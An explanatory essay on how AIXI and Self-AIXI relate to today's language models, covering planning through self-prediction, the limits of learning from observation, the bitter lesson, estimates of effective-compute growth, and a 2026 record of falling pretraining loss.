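The agent Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which predicts the agent's next actions from its past ones. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then acting as the policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI therefore maximizes only over the current action, whereas expectimax also maximizes over the action in every future cycle.

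Say that going left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the game. Going right gives nothing at first but leads to a choice between A, which gives 2, and B, which gives −2. If the agent has no idea which it would pick, it values going right at 0 and goes left. Suppose it ends up on the right anyway. It now compares A and B directly and takes A. With the counting rule that MC-AIXI's context trees use, a single A raises the predicted probability of another A to 3/4, so going right is now worth

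$$\tfrac34\times2-\tfrac14\times2=1$$

The next time, the agent goes right. It has stored the result of planning two steps ahead as a prediction about itself. One-step search, the simpler alternative to MC-AIXI, cannot do this because it always treats actions after the first as random.

The example also shows a weakness, since an agent that never goes right never makes the choice that would change its estimate. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under strong assumptions about how the agent's predictions behave off the path it takes. Kim and Lee have since proved a form of asymptotic optimality for Self-AIXI without these assumptions. Self-AIXI is still uncomputable because it averages over all programs. Its value here is in showing that a good enough predictor could take over most of the planning.

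### From predicting text to acting

AIXI takes its own actions as given, but a language model learns to predict everything in a text, including the decisions of people in it. This difference matters once the model acts. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others does not always provide the causal information needed to learn to make decisions.

Imagine that half of all patients have a disease that only drug A cures, and the other half have one that only drug B cures. Doctors choose the drug using a blood test that does not appear in the written records. In those records, every patient who took either drug recovered, so a perfect predictor of the records predicts certain recovery after either one. If it prescribes drug A without the test, half of its patients stay ill. More records of the same kind, or a larger network, would only increase its confidence in the wrong prediction. To correct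 the error, it has to act and observe the results, or somebody has to supply the missing test results.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining provides this kind of feedback, and its effects have been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to models that reason step by step before they answer.

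This fits the idea of a predictor with a decision-maker on top, but the gains have been less general than one would expect from the comparison with AIXI. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four capability measures around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, developers are improving the abilities they train for, whereas an agent approaching AIXI should improve across computable tasks in general.

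Trained models may also do some of their planning through prediction, as in Self-AIXI. Huxiu describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which models with lower pretraining loss were better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. This doesn't establish that the models plan internally in a way that resembles AIXI's. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much models learn to make decisions implicitly, and how much the software around them supplies the planning that AIXI's definition requires.

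Overall, they write that the theory lends "some support" to the conjecture that pretraining and fine-tuning can go quite far towards general intelligence, if the networks are expressive enough and the training methods powerful enough. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models. Continual learning is a particularly clear difference from AIXI, which never stops learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release.

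### The bitter lesson

The history of AI might still support the claim about computing power, even if the theory doesn't settle it. The best-known argument is in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the field into their programs. This helped in the short run, but general methods that used growing computation later overtook those programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from more computation without limit, and he advised researchers to build in ways of discovering things instead of their own discoveries.

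Sutton's advice describes AIXI rather well. Its definition contains no knowledge of any field, only a way of learning and a way of searching.

Genewein and colleagues agree that more computation allows more learning and planning, since learning is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through possible futures. But they object that brute-force search with more computing power "fails in virtually all non-toy domains". They attribute breakthroughs to more efficient search, using better prior assumptions, rules of thumb, simplified models and learned estimates of how good a position is.

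The two positions can be reconciled, because Sutton compares general methods with hand-built knowledge and doesn't claim that every general method works. Exhaustive search through programs is as general as a method can be, yet it has gained almost nothing from decades of faster hardware. Transformers are also general, but researchers had to invent them. Sutton's lesson is good evidence that computing power was necessary and that the best methods contain little knowledge of particular fields. It is much weaker evidence on whether today's methods need only more computing power.

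In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. The improvement came from working out how to divide the same computation between the size of the network and the amount of data.

### How much of the growth is computing power

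Genewein and colleagues split recent growth into three factors and combine them into "effective compute". By this measure, an algorithm that needs a third as much computation counts the same as tripling the hardware.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 | 58 |
| Spending on computing power | 2.5 | 9,500 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 59,000 |
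| All three together | 11.25 | 32 billion |

They round the total down to a factor of 10 per year and stress that every estimate is uncertain. On these figures, algorithms grew fastest of the three factors and account for about 45% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. With a higher estimate for algorithms that they also cite, a factor of 6 per year, the share is about 58%. Most of the improvement in algorithms came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

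Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of better data and better model-building methods. They trained small models using different combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

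Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year, well below 3. One likely reason is that the experiments were small. Patel and Han think better models helped mainly by making large amounts of computation usable at all, because training runs tend to break down as they grow. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

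*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design reduces the computing power needed by only about 10% in a small training run but by three quarters in one 100,000 times larger. The value of the design and the value of the hardware then depend on each other. The table's division between computing power and ideas is therefore partly artificial, and it can't show that progress came entirely from either one.

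The supply of data may also become a limit. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. They think stronger models may be able to make up for the shortage with simulations and data from their own interactions. This is easier to imagine in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in medicine.

### The pretraining-loss record of 2026

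On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. Outsiders had for years only been able to guess these figures for the leading companies' models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI in terms close to the theory of universal induction. Pachocki writes that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

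His measure, log-perplexity, is the average loss per token on text the model did not see in training, here code from OpenAI's own codebase. Huxiu gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at around 0.76 they began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. For a file of 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual file a probability about $10^{65}$ times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

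Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

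Steady growth in computing power would not normally produce such a bend. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the curve should slowly flatten. Either the amount of computation must have jumped or something else must have changed.

There is no agreed cause. METR's analysis discusses several hypotheses, and the published explanations fall into two groups:

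- **Help from AI.** Huxiu reports that researchers working on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with important insights. One said that an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex had suggested changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up its research, though unevenly. By Huxiu's account, the share of tasks of two to four hours that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.
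- **Delayed human progress.** A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and made use of computing power that had been waiting for it. The user offers this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

Part of the bend could also be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that a change in how it divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison, but the author doubts that the curve's shape is an illusion.

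OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training computation. Such a chart could show whether the newer models learned more from each unit of computation or simply used more units. Until someone publishes it, we can't tell how much of the acceleration computing power explains. Both explanations include new algorithmic work, though. Even in gw's version, the available hardware was of little use until researchers had solved the problems with pretraining.

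Loss also measures only the prediction half of AIXI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in December and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the curve can show that prediction is improving but not how well the model chooses its actions.

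### Approximating AIXI and predicting success

It is one thing to say that today's models approximate AIXI, and another to say that AIXI predicted their success.

The claim that large trained models approximate universal induction is partly right. Pretraining pushes a network towards a Bayesian mixture over the sources of its data, and lower loss means it is closer. But "approximate" means little without a measure of distance. As Sterkenburg argued, for any computable predictor one can find a universal machine that makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The comparison would mean more if a model's remaining errors were shown to shrink on a wide range of computable sources, including ones unlike human text. Grau-Moya and colleagues took a first step towards showing this with small networks. The evidence is weaker still for the half of AIXI that chooses actions, since nobody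 can say how far a model's decisions are from those expectimax would make with the same predictions.

The claim about prediction also has some support. In 2006, Hutter set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that better compression of human knowledge requires more intelligence. Large language models made this connection obvious more than a decade later. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression, and it links this view to Solomonoff induction.

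Hutter was right that compression and intelligence go together, but his prediction was too general to single out large neural networks as the way to get either. A model with billions of weights could not even win his prize, because the rules count the size of the decompression program and limit its running time and memory. AIXI's equation does not include gradient descent, transformers or text from the internet, and the papers that connect them with universal induction mostly appeared after the models had begun to succeed. If neural networks had stopped improving in 2020, that would not have contradicted any theorem about AIXI.
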